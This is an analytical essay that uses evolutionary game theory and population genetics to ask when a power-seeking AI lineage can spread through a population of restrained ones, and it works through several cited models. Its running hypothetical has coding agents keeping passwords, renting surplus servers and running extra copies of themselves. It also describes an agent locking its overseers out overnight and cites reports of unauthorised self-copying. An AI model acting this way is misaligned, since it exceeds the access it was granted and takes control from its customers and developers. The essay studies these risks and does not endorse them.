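# When one power-seeking AI lineage can invade a population of restrained ones

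## AI lineages, their constraints and what invasion means

In evolutionary biology, an invasion occurs when an initially rare type spreads through a population made up almost entirely of another type. Biologists apply the idea to a mutant in a culture of bacteria or a line of cells in a tissue. It also applies to AI systems once they form lines of descent. In the case considered here, most lines observe certain limits on what they will do to gain resources, and one line observes fewer. Invasion analysis is a way to work out whether that line grows at the expense of the others or dies out.

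Suppose that six developers sell coding agents, AI systems that write, test and repair software with little supervision. A customer gives an agent access to some code, a few test servers and a budget for rented computers. In five of the product lines, the agents stay within that access. They ask before using a new password and shut the servers down when the job ends. Agents in the sixth line begin to keep passwords, rent more servers than the job needs and run extra copies of themselves on those servers. Nobody at the sixth company ordered this. The agents began doing it because a round of training rewarded finished jobs, and agents with spare access finished more of them.

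### What an AI lineage passes on

An AI lineage is a line of AI systems linked by descent, in which successors inherit weights, code, instructions or memory. Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Code includes the software around the model, which gives it tools and controls when it runs. Instructions are standing text, such as the system prompt a developer places before every conversation. Memory consists of notes that an agent writes and later systems read. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of system prompts, memory states, tool libraries, adapters (small sets of add-on weights) and merges (combinations of several models into one).

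A limit on behaviour is easier to lose from some of these places than from others. Editing one line of text can remove an instruction never to start extra copies, and the agent itself may make that edit. Removing the same limit from the weights usually takes more training. Rana and Singh point to Continual Harness, in which an agent can refine its own prompt, skills and memory during a run, so a heritable change no longer has to wait for a product release. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations.

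How broadly to define an AI lineage is partly a matter of choice. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, counts even a model trained from scratch as a descendant of earlier models, because its developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. By that definition, nearly all commercial models belong to one interconnected family. For the coding agents, it is more useful to define a lineage narrowly, as one developer's successive versions and all their running copies and customised variants.

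*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (Vallier, 2025) treats running copies as transient workers and the lineage as what endures. When a coding agent finishes its job and stops, it leaves the population, but its lineage loses nothing if the next job starts another copy from the same weights.

A lineage can gain share when customers or the agents run more copies of it, when each copy gets more computing resources, or when developers train more successors from it, whether the company's own next version or another firm's model built on the same weights. A lineage with few copies may still hold most of the rented servers, so anyone claiming that a lineage is spreading needs to specify whether they are measuring copies or computing resources.

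### The conditions for natural selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the standard conditions for evolution by natural selection in 1970. Members of a population must differ (variation), descendants must resemble their ancestors (inheritance), and the differences must go with different rates of survival and reproduction (unequal reproduction). These conditions don't require genes or living matter, and researchers have long run evolution inside computers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) presents such evolving programs as real instances of evolution, not just simulations of it.

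AI systems now vary, since developers sell different models and customers alter them further. They also inherit traits, though less tidily than animals do. Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that improvements in AI pass between lineages as well as down them, and that a new version may be a wholesale redesign, whereas evolution in nature mostly takes small steps. They also think it is unclear where most of the variation will come from. In complex cells, copying and repair together let through at most about one mutation per ten billion DNA letters per generation, while a company that retrains a model can deliberately change as much as it likes at once.

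The third condition, unequal reproduction, is only partly met. Some models run in very large numbers while developers retire others, but people still make most of the decisions that produce this inequality. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by copying itself with slight variations and competing in the wild. According to Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, even when developers use cycles of variation and selection to improve prompts and whole models, humans set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this division of labour with equations in which a program determines which successors it proposes and humans determine how much computing resource each program's descendants receive.

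There are exceptions, at least in demonstrations. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and other work in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host computers. They add that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Such copying shows that some AI systems can replicate, but not that there is a population of self-copying systems in which some variants outgrow others.

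Lewontin's conditions don't specify who does the selecting, so dog breeding satisfies them. Biologists and philosophers dispute whether human selection keeps AI "domesticated" or whether AI could go "feral", but each lineage's share of the population is calculated the same way in both cases. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) raises a stronger doubt. It describes today's large language models as cases of "persistence without descent", because developers retrain and update them and the improvements accumulate, but nothing reproduces as an organism does. That seems to describe a single company's flagship model fairly, but it fits a market less well, because copies of rival lines run side by side and their proportions change from month to month. Those inherited differences and unequal growth are enough to start an invasion analysis.

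### Constraints, power-seeking, residents and invaders

A constraint is an inherited limit on what a system will do to gain resources, copies or influence. A limit imposed by the system's environment doesn't count. For example, if a customer's network blocks every new server, agents from all six lines stay within budget. Without the block, only five lines do, because those five have a constraint.

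Constraints vary in strength. Hendrycks contrasts an agent told "don't break the law" with one told "don't get caught breaking the law", and expects the second to do better in competition. A restrained lineage follows the constraints common in its population, and an unconstrained lineage follows fewer of them. "Unconstrained" is therefore a relative term, and the sixth company's agents may still refuse to delete a customer's files or write a virus.

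Power-seeking means acquiring resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs, whether or not there is a conscious motive. An agent that rents forty servers for a test that needs forty becomes power-seeking in this sense if it still holds them the next day, even if the cause is a badly written clean-up routine. Power-seeking is distinct from having weak constraints. A weakly constrained agent may overreach only on the rare occasions when there is an opening and a large gain, so a customer could easily watch it for a week and see nothing unusual.

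The resident is the type that makes up nearly all of a population. The invader is the initially rare type that may spread in it. In the coding market, the five restrained lines together form the resident because they share the constraints at issue, even though they compete with one another for customers. The labels depend only on how common each type is, so if nearly every agent hoarded passwords, the first line to hand them back would be the invader.

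### Fitness is a growth rate

Fitness is the rate at which a lineage's share of running copies or computing resources grows. It doesn't measure merit, so a lineage may be fit even though it writes worse code than its rivals, or may vanish despite being excellent because its developer ran out of money.

Suppose that the sixth line holds 1 percent of the computing resources in the market. Over a month, the resources of the five resident lines grow by 20 percent and those of the sixth by 32 percent. The sixth then holds about 1.1 percent, and if both rates continue, it will match the other five combined after roughly four years. If it had grown by only 15 percent, its resources would still have increased, but its share would have fallen to about 0.96 percent. An invader therefore has to grow faster than the residents, and producing more copies is not enough by itself.

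Growth also compounds, which makes averages treacherous. In Lo and Zhao's model all members of a lineage inherit the same tendency, to take action *a* with probability *f* and action *b* otherwise. In each generation the environment favours one of the two actions, *a* with probability *p*. Members that chose the favoured action leave *m* offspring each, and the rest leave none. The lineage therefore multiplies by *mf* or by *m*(1 − *f*), and Lo and Zhao take the expected logarithm of that factor as its growth rate:

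log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* equals *p*. If *a* is more likely to win, a lineage that always takes *a* has the most offspring on average, but it dies out in the first generation that favours *b*.

The coding agents can illustrate a milder version. Suppose the sixth line grows by 32 percent in nine months out of ten, but in the tenth angry customers revoke access and its resources halve. Its average monthly growth is 23.8 percent, above the resident's steady 20. Over the long run, however, it compounds at about 19.8 percent a month and slowly loses share. A lineage's fitness therefore depends on its bad months as much as on its good ones, and a short record of success is weak evidence of an invasion.

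Harris shows that the long-run outcome in his model depends on the success of the descendants that a program designs, and that the program's own immediate fitness is a poor guide to this. A coding agent could win many customers and still leave no descendants if every attempt to build its next version failed.

A lineage can invade without wanting to spread. Gene variants that help their own copying become common, though genes want nothing. Boudry and Friederich mention the floppy ears of the cocker spaniel, which spread because breeders liked them. In the coding market, customers renew contracts with agents that finish jobs, and the developer trains the next version from the one that sold. The new version inherits the habit of keeping passwords, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, argues that a deployed language model has no stake in its own propagation.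 He may well be right, but the sixth line could still gain share through the choices of customers and developers. Hendrycks, whose conclusions Boudry rejects, agrees with him on the narrower point that selection can favour selfish behaviour in systems that have no selfish intent.

### Replacement, conversion and seizure

Suppose that a year later far more of the coding agents in use are keeping passwords and renting surplus servers. This could have happened through replacement or conversion. In a replacement, copies of the sixth lineage now run where copies of the other five used to run. In a conversion, the old systems are still in place but have adopted the new behaviour, perhaps because a rival developer studied the sixth company's sales and loosened its own instructions, or because agents from other lineages read notes that the sixth lineage's agents had left in a shared code base.

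An identity known as the Price equation, after the geneticist George Price, keeps the two apart. Harris derives it in this form:

change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*f̄*, *z*) + Σ *x*ˢ(*z′* − *z*)

Here *z* is any trait, *f* is each type's growth factor, and *f̄* is the population's average growth factor. *x*ˢ is each type's share after selection, and *z′* is the average trait among that type's descendants. The first term, the covariance between growth and the trait, captures replacement. The second captures change within lines of descent. Harris calls it the mutation term, but the algebra doesn't depend on what causes the change, so the term also covers conversion.

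Let *z* be 1 for an agent that takes surplus access and 0 for one that does not. Suppose that in the month when the sixth lineage grew from 1 percent of the market to 1.1 percent, an update also made 2 percent of the resident's capacity start taking surplus access. The share of the market that takes surplus access would then rise from 1 percent to about 3.1 percent. Replacement of the resident by the sixth lineage would account for only about a twentieth of that rise. An observer who measured only the behaviour would think the sixth lineage had roughly tripled its share, when it had grown by a tenth.

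Conversion therefore seriously complicates any evolutionary account of AI. Boudry and Friederich conclude that as developers share improvements across lineages, the branches of descent tangle and natural selection "loses traction". Merging adds to the problem because a merged model has more than one parent and may take its constraints from any of them. Invasion analysis still works in such a population if the analyst tracks lineage and behaviour separately.

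The theory of invasion describes how one lineage replaces others, so it doesn't cover seizure, in which a single system that is already running takes control at once. A coding agent with wide access might lock its customers and its developer out of their own servers in a night. Its lineage would not need to gain share first, so the lineage's growth rate in the months before would give little warning. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside for a similar reason. In their view, a catastrophe caused by a deceptive AI system counts as Darwinian only if selfishness built up gradually over many generations.

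Cancer is the natural comparison because the cells of a body descend from one cell and inherit limits on when they divide, and a cell line that loses some of these limits can take share from its neighbours without any cell intending it. Biologists have also studied the body's defences in detail and know of lineages that escaped them altogether, such as the tumours Rainey describes in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, which pass from animal to animal and now evolve as populations of their own.

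## When a rare unconstrained lineage grows

The sixth line of coding agents grew by 32 percent a month against the residents' 20 percent, whatever its market share. In other cases, a lineage's advantage can change as it spreads. An agent that seizes spare servers does well among agents that hand servers back, but finds few left to seize among other hoarders, so its lineage may spread easily at first and then stall. A different lineage may struggle while it is rare and become very hard to stop once it is common. These cases can be separated with a little algebra from evolutionary game theory, which studies populations in which each type's success depends on the other types present.

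### The test for a rare newcomer

Suppose that coding agents meet in pairs, and that each pair shares one pool of rented servers. A payoff is what a meeting adds to a lineage's growth rate. There are four:

- *a* goes to a restrained agent that meets a restrained agent.
- *b* goes to a restrained agent that meets an unconstrained one.
- *c* goes to an unconstrained agent that meets a restrained one.
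- *d* goes to an unconstrained agent that meets an unconstrained one.

While the sixth line is very rare, almost every agent's partner is restrained, so the residents earn *a* and the sixth line earns *c*. The sixth line grows if *c* exceeds *a*. If *c* equals *a*, growth depends on the few meetings with unconstrained agents, and the sixth line grows if *d* exceeds *b*.

Restraint is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if every rare alternative fails this test. That requires *a* to exceed *c*, or *a* to equal *c* while *b* exceeds *d*. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) introduced the definition, and Maynard Smith's 1982 book on evolution and game theory made it standard.

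Some animals fight with restraint. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and a mule deer buck holds back when its opponent turns and exposes an unprotected flank. Biologists had usually explained this restraint as good for the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it could also benefit the individual. They simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. A win scored 60 points and a serious injury scored −100, and each dangerous move had a 10 percent chance of causing injury.

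A "Mouse" never makes a dangerous move and retreats from any opponent that does. A "Hawk" always makes dangerous moves. Two Mice averaged 29 points each. When a Hawk met a Mouse, the Hawk averaged 80 and the Mouse 19.5, while two Hawks averaged −19.5 each. Hawks can therefore invade Mice, since 80 exceeds 29, and Mice can invade Hawks, since 19.5 exceeds −19.5. A "Retaliator" avoids dangerous moves until its opponent makes one, and then hits back. Two Retaliators also averaged 29 each. Because Retaliators hit back, a Hawk among them averaged only −18.1 and so could not invade.

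This defence has a gap. Maynard Smith and Price call Retaliator an ESS, but a Mouse among Retaliators also averages 29, and the two strategies tie again when their opponent is a Mouse, so Retaliator narrowly fails the formal definition. Nothing in the payoffs stops Mice from becoming more common by chance, so a population can lose its protection while every member still behaves well. Once Mice pass about 7 percent, a strategy that occasionally attacks, and presses on against anyone who doesn't hit back, does better than Retaliator.

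### From payoffs to shares

The test covers only the start of an invasion. To follow it further, let *x* be the unconstrained lineage's share of the population and let *S*(*x*) be its growth rate minus the resident's at that share. Then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*S*(*x*)

The factor *x* appears because only existing copies lead to further copies, and the factor 1 − *x* appears because an invader can take share only from the remaining residents. The direction of change depends only on the sign of *S*(*x*).

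If agents meet at random, a fraction 1 − *x* of anyone's partners are restrained and a fraction *x* are unconstrained. The advantage is then

*S*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)(*c* − *a*) + *x*(*d* − *b*)

This is a straight line, *S*(*x*) = *s*₀ + *gx*. The starting value, *s*₀ = *c* − *a*, is the lineage's advantage when rare. The slope, *g* = (*d* − *b*) − (*c* − *a*), is how much that advantage changes as the lineage goes from rare to universal. Three sets of invented payoffs, expressed as growth per period, illustrate the basic patterns.

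| Advantage | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *S*(*x*) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.05 | The invader takes over |
| Shrinks with share | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 − 0.10*x* | The types settle at half each |
| Grows with share | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.02 + 0.10*x* | The invader fails below 20 percent and wins above it |

With a constant advantage, the odds *x*/(1 − *x*) grow at a steady rate of 0.05. A lineage that begins as 1 copy in 10,000 reaches half the population after ln(9,999)/0.05 periods, which is about 184. It takes half of that time to reach 1 percent. Growing from 10 percent to 90 percent takes only 88 periods, so most of the visible change comes late. If *c* equalled *a*, and the lineage gained its 0.05 only in meetings between its own copies, it would take about 200,000 periods to reach half the population.

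A type can take over a population and leave everyone with a lower payoff. This happens in the standard prisoner's dilemma, which Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play by writing programs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*. Two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. A defector that meets a cooperator earns 5, and the cooperator earns nothing. Defectors therefore earn 2 more than cooperators when defectors are rare and 1 more when nearly everyone defects. Because defectors earn more however common they are, they replace the cooperators, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 1.

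In the table's second pattern, a rare invader grows 0.05 per period faster than the residents because nearly everyone it meets hands servers back. It meets more hoarders as it spreads, and its advantage disappears when it reaches half the population. Above half, the restrained agents grow faster, so the market returns to an even split. Both types then grow by 0.175 per period, less than the residents' 0.20 before the invasion. Hawks among Mice follow the same pattern, and with the simulated payoffs the population settles at about 57 percent Hawks.

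Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, conclude that contests between opponents in the same position are likely to have a mixed evolutionarily stable strategy. In a half-and-half mixture, half the agents may always hoard, or every agent may hoard half the time. Counting only hoarded servers would not distinguish these cases, but in the second there would be no separate unconstrained lineage to remove.

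Early growth is also a poor guide to where an invasion will end. A lineage that starts at 1 in 10,000 takes about 92 periods to reach 1 percent whether its advantage is constant or shrinking, and its growth until then is almost identical in both cases. With a constant advantage it goes on to take the whole market, but with a shrinking one it stops halfway.

### When power yields more power

The table's third pattern could arise if unconstrained agents shared stolen passwords and surplus servers. An agent with no such partners mostly annoys its customers, and its lineage loses 0.02 per period relative to the residents. When the lineage reaches the threshold share *x*\*, 20 percent of the market, its agents meet each other often enough to do as well as the residents, and *S*(*x*) changes from negative to positive. A lineage that starts at 15 percent shrinks to 1 percent in about 217 periods,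 while one that starts at 25 percent reaches half the market in about 82.

Both the all-restrained market and the all-unconstrained market are then stable, and which one emerges depends on the market's history. Small trials are therefore misleading. A developer that tested an unconstrained version on 1 percent of its customers would see it lose ground, and might conclude that a full launch would be safe. But if the full launch put the version on 25 percent of the market at once, it would come to dominate under the same payoffs.

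A lineage could pass the threshold without growing through the range where it is at a disadvantage. A large developer could switch all its customers to it on the same day, or several developers could loosen their instructions in the same season. In a finite population, chance can also carry a lineage past the threshold, and under the one-third rule the odds depend on whether the threshold is below one third.

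Vallier uses the same equation for the share of an aligned type, roughly one that behaves as its human overseers intend, and calls the threshold a "point of no return". In the example here, that point comes when restrained systems fall below 80 percent. He also describes a commercial reason that advantage can increase with size. If computing providers serve their largest platforms first, larger platforms get better service, which attracts more customers. Giving all platforms equal priority would remove this source of increasing advantage.

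Retaliation can also create a threshold, and a much higher one. With Maynard Smith and Price's payoffs, Hawks competing with Retaliators decline whenever they make up less than about 94 percent of the population. Above that share, Retaliators are too rare to matter, and a Retaliator loses slightly more to Hawks than a Hawk does. Policing among AI lineages would work similarly if enough of them took part.

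### Who meets whom

All these results assume that agents meet at random. But customers could admit only agents with audited records to a shared pool of servers, so that restrained systems would deal mainly with each other. Biologists call this assortment, and it can protect restraint even where an unconstrained lineage would otherwise win.

The donation game shows how much assortment is enough to stop a rare unconstrained lineage from growing. In each meeting, a restrained agent gives up something worth *k* to its own lineage's growth, such as a server, and its partner's lineage gains *B*. An unconstrained agent accepts such gifts but gives none. Assortment is the probability *r* that an agent is matched with its own type; otherwise it meets a random member of the population.

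A restrained agent then meets another restrained agent with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*), and an unconstrained agent meets one with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *x*). The difference between those probabilities is *r* at every share. Restrained agents therefore receive *rB* more in gifts than unconstrained agents do, and they pay *k* for giving. The invader's advantage is

*S* = *k* − *rB*

Restraint holds when *rB* is greater than *k*. With no assortment (*r* = 0), the invader keeps a constant advantage of *k*, however large the benefit it destroys. The inequality has the form of Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton used to explain why animals help their relatives. In his setting, *r* is relatedness, and kinship brings helpers together.

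Vallier applies the rule to AI lineages that share computing resources, with *k* at 0.15 and *B* at 0.40. For an open market of unrelated systems, he sets *r* at 0.1, which gives an unconstrained lineage an advantage of 0.11. For systems fine-tuned from one base model, he sets *r* at 0.5, which gives it a disadvantage of 0.05. The break-even value of *r* is 0.375. His printed proof doesn't yield the rule because it gives both types the same benefit from relatives, but the derivation above does.

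His suggestion that shared code raises *r* has a more practical difficulty, because *r* depends on whether partners share the constraint in question. The sixth line of coding agents could have almost the same weights as a restrained rival and differ only in not returning passwords. If the two deal with each other freely, their common ancestry gives no protection. Disclosing code would help only if developers or customers used it to pick restrained partners.

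Assortment can also help the invader. A rare unconstrained agent that meets its own kind with probability *r* earns (1 − *r*)*c* + *rd*, and its lineage grows if that exceeds *a*. In the market where the invader exploits restrained partners, *d* is only 0.10, and an *r* above one third prevents the lineage from growing while rare. In the market where power yields more power, *d* is 0.24, above the residents' 0.20. An *r* of 0.2 then lowers the threshold from 20 percent to 10, and above one third the threshold disappears. Copies of the sixth line that run in one data centre and share their passwords could form a cluster with an *r* this high. Keeping restrained systems together is therefore a good defence against a lineage that exploits others, but it is dangerous if the lineage's members profit from meeting each other.

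### Restraint as a matter of degree

A lineage can also loosen its constraints a little at a time. Let *z* be a lineage's level of restraint, from 0 for none to 1 for everything common in the original population. Restraint earns trust, and suppose that customers' extra work adds 0.04*z* to growth. It also costs 0.05*z*² in refused and delayed jobs, so the first constraints are cheap and the last ones expensive. The net effect on growth is

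*W*(*z*) = 0.04*z* − 0.05*z*²

When a rare variant with restraint *y* enters a population whose restraint is *z*, its invasion fitness is its growth rate in the conditions the residents create. *Evolutionarily singular strategies and the adaptive growth and branching* (Geritz, Kisdi and colleagues, 1998) takes this definition from a 1992 paper by Metz, Nisbet and Geritz, and assumes that the resident population has stopped growing. In an expanding market, we subtract the resident's growth rate, so invasion fitness becomes the same quantity as *s*₀, which here is *W*(*y*) − *W*(*z*).

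A small increase in restraint changes growth at the rate 0.04 − 0.10*z*, and this slope determines which slightly different variants can invade. At *z* = 0.9 the slope is −0.05, so a slightly less restrained variant can invade, and then its own slightly less restrained descendant can too. Restraint keeps falling until *z* = 0.4, where the slope is zero. A population that began at 0.1 would climb to the same level, because extra restraint increases growth when *z* is below 0.4. If customers' trust were worth half as much, restraint would settle at 0.2.

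Adaptive dynamics, the method of following such small successive replacements, distinguishes two properties that are both often called "stable". A level of restraint is uninvadable if every nearby variant fails against residents at that level. It is attracting if a population that starts some distance away moves towards it by small steps. The stopping point of 0.4 has both properties, but Geritz and colleagues show that a level can have either without the other.

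Suppose that customers judge each agent against the prevailing standard, and that the invasion fitness of a variant is

0.10(*z* − 0.6)(*y* − *z*) − 0.05(*y* − *z*)²

If all residents are at 0.6, the first term vanishes and every variant loses, so restraint of 0.6 is uninvadable. But if one bad update leaves all the residents at 0.55, the first term favours less restraint, and a slightly less restrained variant invades. Each such invasion increases the advantage of the next step down, until no restraint is left. An inspector who tested the original population against every nearby variant would have passed it as secure and missed that it couldn't recover from a shift in the residents themselves.

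The opposite failure occurs if an unusual agent picks up customers whom the residents serve badly. We can represent this by adding 0.08(*y* − *z*)² to the original invasion fitness *W*(*y*) − *W*(*z*). Small steps still bring the population to 0.4, because the added term is negligible compared with the effect of the slope when differences are small. At 0.4, however, the slope is zero and a variant's invasion fitness is 0.03(*y* − 0.4)², which is positive on both sides of 0.4. The population then splits into a more restrained branch and a less restrained one, which move apart. Geritz and colleagues call this evolutionary branching.

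The worked example has three habitats of equal size, each with its own best trait value. The outcome depends on the ratio of the distance between the best values to the range of conditions an individual can tolerate. When that ratio is below 1.22, the population settles on one generalist type. Between 1.22 and 2.10 it splits into two types, and above 2.10 it eventually becomes three specialists. The set of three specialists exists and resists small mutations once the ratio exceeds 1.93, but between 1.93 and 2.10 a population that starts with one or two types can't reach it by small steps. In an AI market, customers who want very different amounts of restraint would take the place of the habitats.

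Branching can occur only if lineages affect one another through at least two quantities, such as the supply of cautious customers and the supply of reckless ones. Some markets would not meet this condition. If lineages compete through a single quantity, such as the price of computing, Geritz and colleagues find that only one type can persist.

### When an invader replaces its parent

A variant that can invade usually goes on to replace the residents if it differs from them only slightly. Adaptive dynamics relies on this principle, which biologists summarise as "invasion implies replacement".

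Two tests show why. The first places a few variants among residents, and the second places a few residents among variants. To take over, the variant must grow in the first test and the resident must shrink in the second. For types that barely differ, invasion fitness is approximately the slope times the difference between them. Swapping the types reverses the sign of that difference but barely changes the slope, so one type grows in both tests and the other shrinks in both. This fails near a point where the slope is zero, because the curvature matters more than the slope there.

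It can also fail when a successor differs greatly from its parent. In the market that rewards unusual agents, a variant at 0.8 has an invasion fitness of 0.0053 among residents at 0.9. Once the variant is common, a rare agent at 0.9 has an invasion fitness of −0.0037, so the old type disappears. A variant at 0.1 can also invade residents at 0.9, with an invasion fitness of 0.059. But a rare agent at 0.9 among agents at 0.1 has an invasion fitness of 0.043, so the old type can recover from near-extinction, and the two types coexist.

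A large change may also fail where a small one would succeed. In the simpler market without the reward for being different, residents at 0.6 lose to a variant at 0.5 but defeat one at 0. A variant that drops every constraint at once loses more through reduced trust than it gains by taking jobs it would otherwise refuse. Testing only the most extreme version of an AI system could therefore make milder versions look safer than they are.

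Boudry and Friederich observe that a new AI version may be a wholesale redesign. This is a serious problem for this branch of the theory, because a single release could lower restraint from 0.9 to 0.1. With a change that large, a lineage's success while rare no longer settles the end state, so one needs the payoffs across the whole range of population shares.

Geritz and colleagues also assume that each population settles before the next variant arrives. A lineage that starts at 1 in 10,000 with an advantage of 0.05 per week needs about three and a half years to reach half the market, and developers would release many new versions in that time. The predictions still held in simulations where new mutants often arrived before the population had settled, and they held fairly well with larger mutations. But the simulations used simple models of habitats and competition, so they are only limited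 evidence that the predictions would hold for AI products.

### Stable mixtures of many AI types

Vallier's December 2025 preprint extends the analysis to many AI lineages at once. He looks for an "evolutionarily stable distribution of intelligence", a set of population shares in which every type present earns the same return on computing resources, no absent type would earn more than the average, and no small change in the shares would raise that average.

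The theory assumes that lineages compete for a fixed total of resources and that higher returns bring faster growth. New types appear rarely, and each lineage picks the mix of agents that best serves its own objective. Vallier derives from these assumptions that a stable mixture contains no more types than there are binding constraints on resources. With one limit on budget and one on computing capacity, at most two types survive, which he describes as a few expensive planners and many cheap executors.

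His numerical example doesn't produce that pair. The planner returns 8 for a cost of 5 and a load of 4, while the executor returns 1 for a cost and load of 1. The planner returns more per unit of both budget and capacity, so a lineage would run only planners, except for executors in any leftover space too small for a planner.

A more important assumption of Vallier's main stability theorem is that when shares shift, the side effects on everyone's returns stay smaller than the direct effect of selection. Under this assumption, average returns never fall. In the donation game, the ratio of side effects to direct selection is *B*/*k*, so the assumption holds only when the recipient gains less from a gift than the giver loses. With Vallier's figures of *B* = 0.40 and *k* = 0.15, the ratio is about 2.7. The theorem therefore excludes markets in which an unconstrained lineage gains by doing greater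 damage to others.

The same game is a counterexample to his claim that a stable distribution always exists. If everyone gives, the average return is at its highest, but a non-giver would earn more than the average. If nobody gives, no giver can invade, but a small increase in giving would raise the average. In any mixture, givers and non-givers earn different returns, so no state meets all three conditions. Vallier reports that a computer proof assistant fully checked the existence theorem, but the statement printed in the preprint is false, and such a check can only confirm the statement that someone entered.

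The problems come from requiring a stable mixture to maximise average returns. The ordinary ESS test doesn't require this, and it correctly identifies the population in which nobody gives as stable when there is no assortment. These problems invalidate the general assurance that competition among AI lineages leads to a stable and efficient mixture, but they don't affect Vallier's equation for changing shares, since it is the standard one.

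Vallier's best-known conclusion on this subject, which he calls "personality engineering failure", depends on the separate assumption that aligned behaviour earns less than unaligned behaviour in competition and that selection responds only to earnings. It then follows in two lines of algebra that the ratio of aligned to unaligned systems falls towards zero, however well their developers designed them at the start. This is the constant-advantage case again, or one in which the advantage varies but stays clearly positive.

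The premise is the part that needs evidence. Vallier himself allows for exceptions where nobody competes for resources, institutions reward aligned behaviour, or rules limit how far systems can be modified. In the trust example, even a small growth advantage can let restraint spread. With those payoffs, a lineage at 0.4 outgrows one with no restraint by 0.008 per period. If the two begin with equal shares, the restrained lineage holds about 69 percent after 100 periods.

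## Chance, population size and repeated origins

A new lineage often starts as a single copy, and the smooth equation for *S*(*x*) leaves out the chance that this copy has no successors. Suppose a market has a constant size, and one coding agent in it picks up the habit of keeping passwords. Restrained agents leave one successor a month on average, and the habit raises this agent's average to 1.05. If the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of independent random events do, the agent has a 35 percent chance of leaving no successors, which would end its lineage within a month despite its advantage.

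### The odds for a single copy

The statistician R. A. Fisher began analysing this problem in 1922. He realised that he could follow the carriers of a very rare mutation separately from the rest of the population, as *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains. J. B. S. Haldane built on this argument in 1927 and found that a new type with a small advantage *s* becomes established with a probability of about 2*s*.

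The derivation is short. Let π be the probability that a lineage founded by one copy survives. The lineage dies out only if the lines of all the founder's successors die out. With a Poisson number of successors averaging 1 + *s*, this gives

1 − π = e^(−(1 + *s*)π)

When *s* and π are small, the right-hand side is close to 1 − (1 + *s*)π + π²/2, so *s*π is about π²/2 and π is about 2*s*. For the agent with a 5 percent advantage, the approximation gives 10 percent and the exact equation gives 9.4 percent, so its lineage fails about nine times in ten.

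The 2*s* approximation gets worse as the advantage *s* grows. At *s* = 0.5 it implies certain success, while the exact probability is 58 percent. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports the same pattern in simulations. Each run placed one variant in a population of 250,000 and followed it until it vanished or took over, with 200,000 runs for each value of *s*. The success rate stayed close to 2*s* for small advantages and fell below it for larger ones.

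Haldane's result assumes a large population of constant size, an advantage that doesn't change while the type is rare, carriers that succeed or fail independently, and fairly little chance variation in how many successors each carrier leaves. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* (Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues, 2021) gives the more general chance of establishment as 2*s*/ρ², where *s* is the advantage and ρ² is the variance in the number of successors. In Haldane's case ρ² is close to 1, but it could be much larger for AI agents. If one agent in twenty leaves twenty successors and the rest leave none, ρ² is about 19, and a type with a 5 percent advantage becomes established about once in 200 attempts.

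Any new lineage is more likely to survive in a growing market, whether or not it is restrained. In the earlier example, the residents' resources grew by 20 percent a month and the sixth line's by 32 percent. If copies increased at the same rates, a lineage founded by one unconstrained copy would have about a 44 percent chance of surviving, compared with about 31 percent for a lineage founded by one restrained copy. Survival in a growing market is therefore weak evidence that a lineage has an advantage.

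Luck also matters less as copies accumulate. In the proof by Boenkost and colleagues, a type almost certainly grows to a sizeable share of the population once its number of copies is well above 1/*s*, which is 20 for a 5 percent advantage.

### The Moran process

Haldane's argument covers only the phase when the invading lineage is rare. To find the probability that a lineage takes over a population of limited size, biologists often use a model that Patrick Moran proposed in 1958. The population always has *N* members. At each step, one member reproduces and its offspring replaces a member picked at random. An invader is *r* times as likely to reproduce as a resident, so *r* = 1.05 means a constant advantage of 5 percent.

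The number of invaders changes only when a member of one type replaces a member of the other. *On the Fixation Probability of Superstars* (2012) describes the result as a random walk with a bias of *r*, because the next change is always *r* times as likely to be an increase as a decrease. It follows that each extra copy at the start adds 1/*r* times as much to the probability of takeover as the copy before it. Adding up these contributions gives the probability of takeover from *k* copies:

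(1 − 1/*r*ᵏ)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ)

A single invader takes over with probability (1 − 1/*r*)/(1 − 1/*r*ᴺ). For a neutral invader, with *r* = 1, the probability is 1/*N*.

| Population size | 5 percent disadvantage | Neutral | 5 percent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.9% | 10% | 12.3% |
| 100 | 0.03% | 1% | 4.8% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.1% | 4.8% |

In a population of 100, a single invader with a 5 percent advantage is nearly five times as likely to take over as a neutral one, but it still fails more than 95 percent of the time. If such invaders arise independently 14 times, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.952¹⁴, or about one half.

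The figure of 4.8 percent is roughly half of Haldane's because the number of successors a member leaves in its lifetime varies more in the Moran process. The variance is about 2, so 2*s*/ρ² comes to about *s*. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, derive the same value for large populations.

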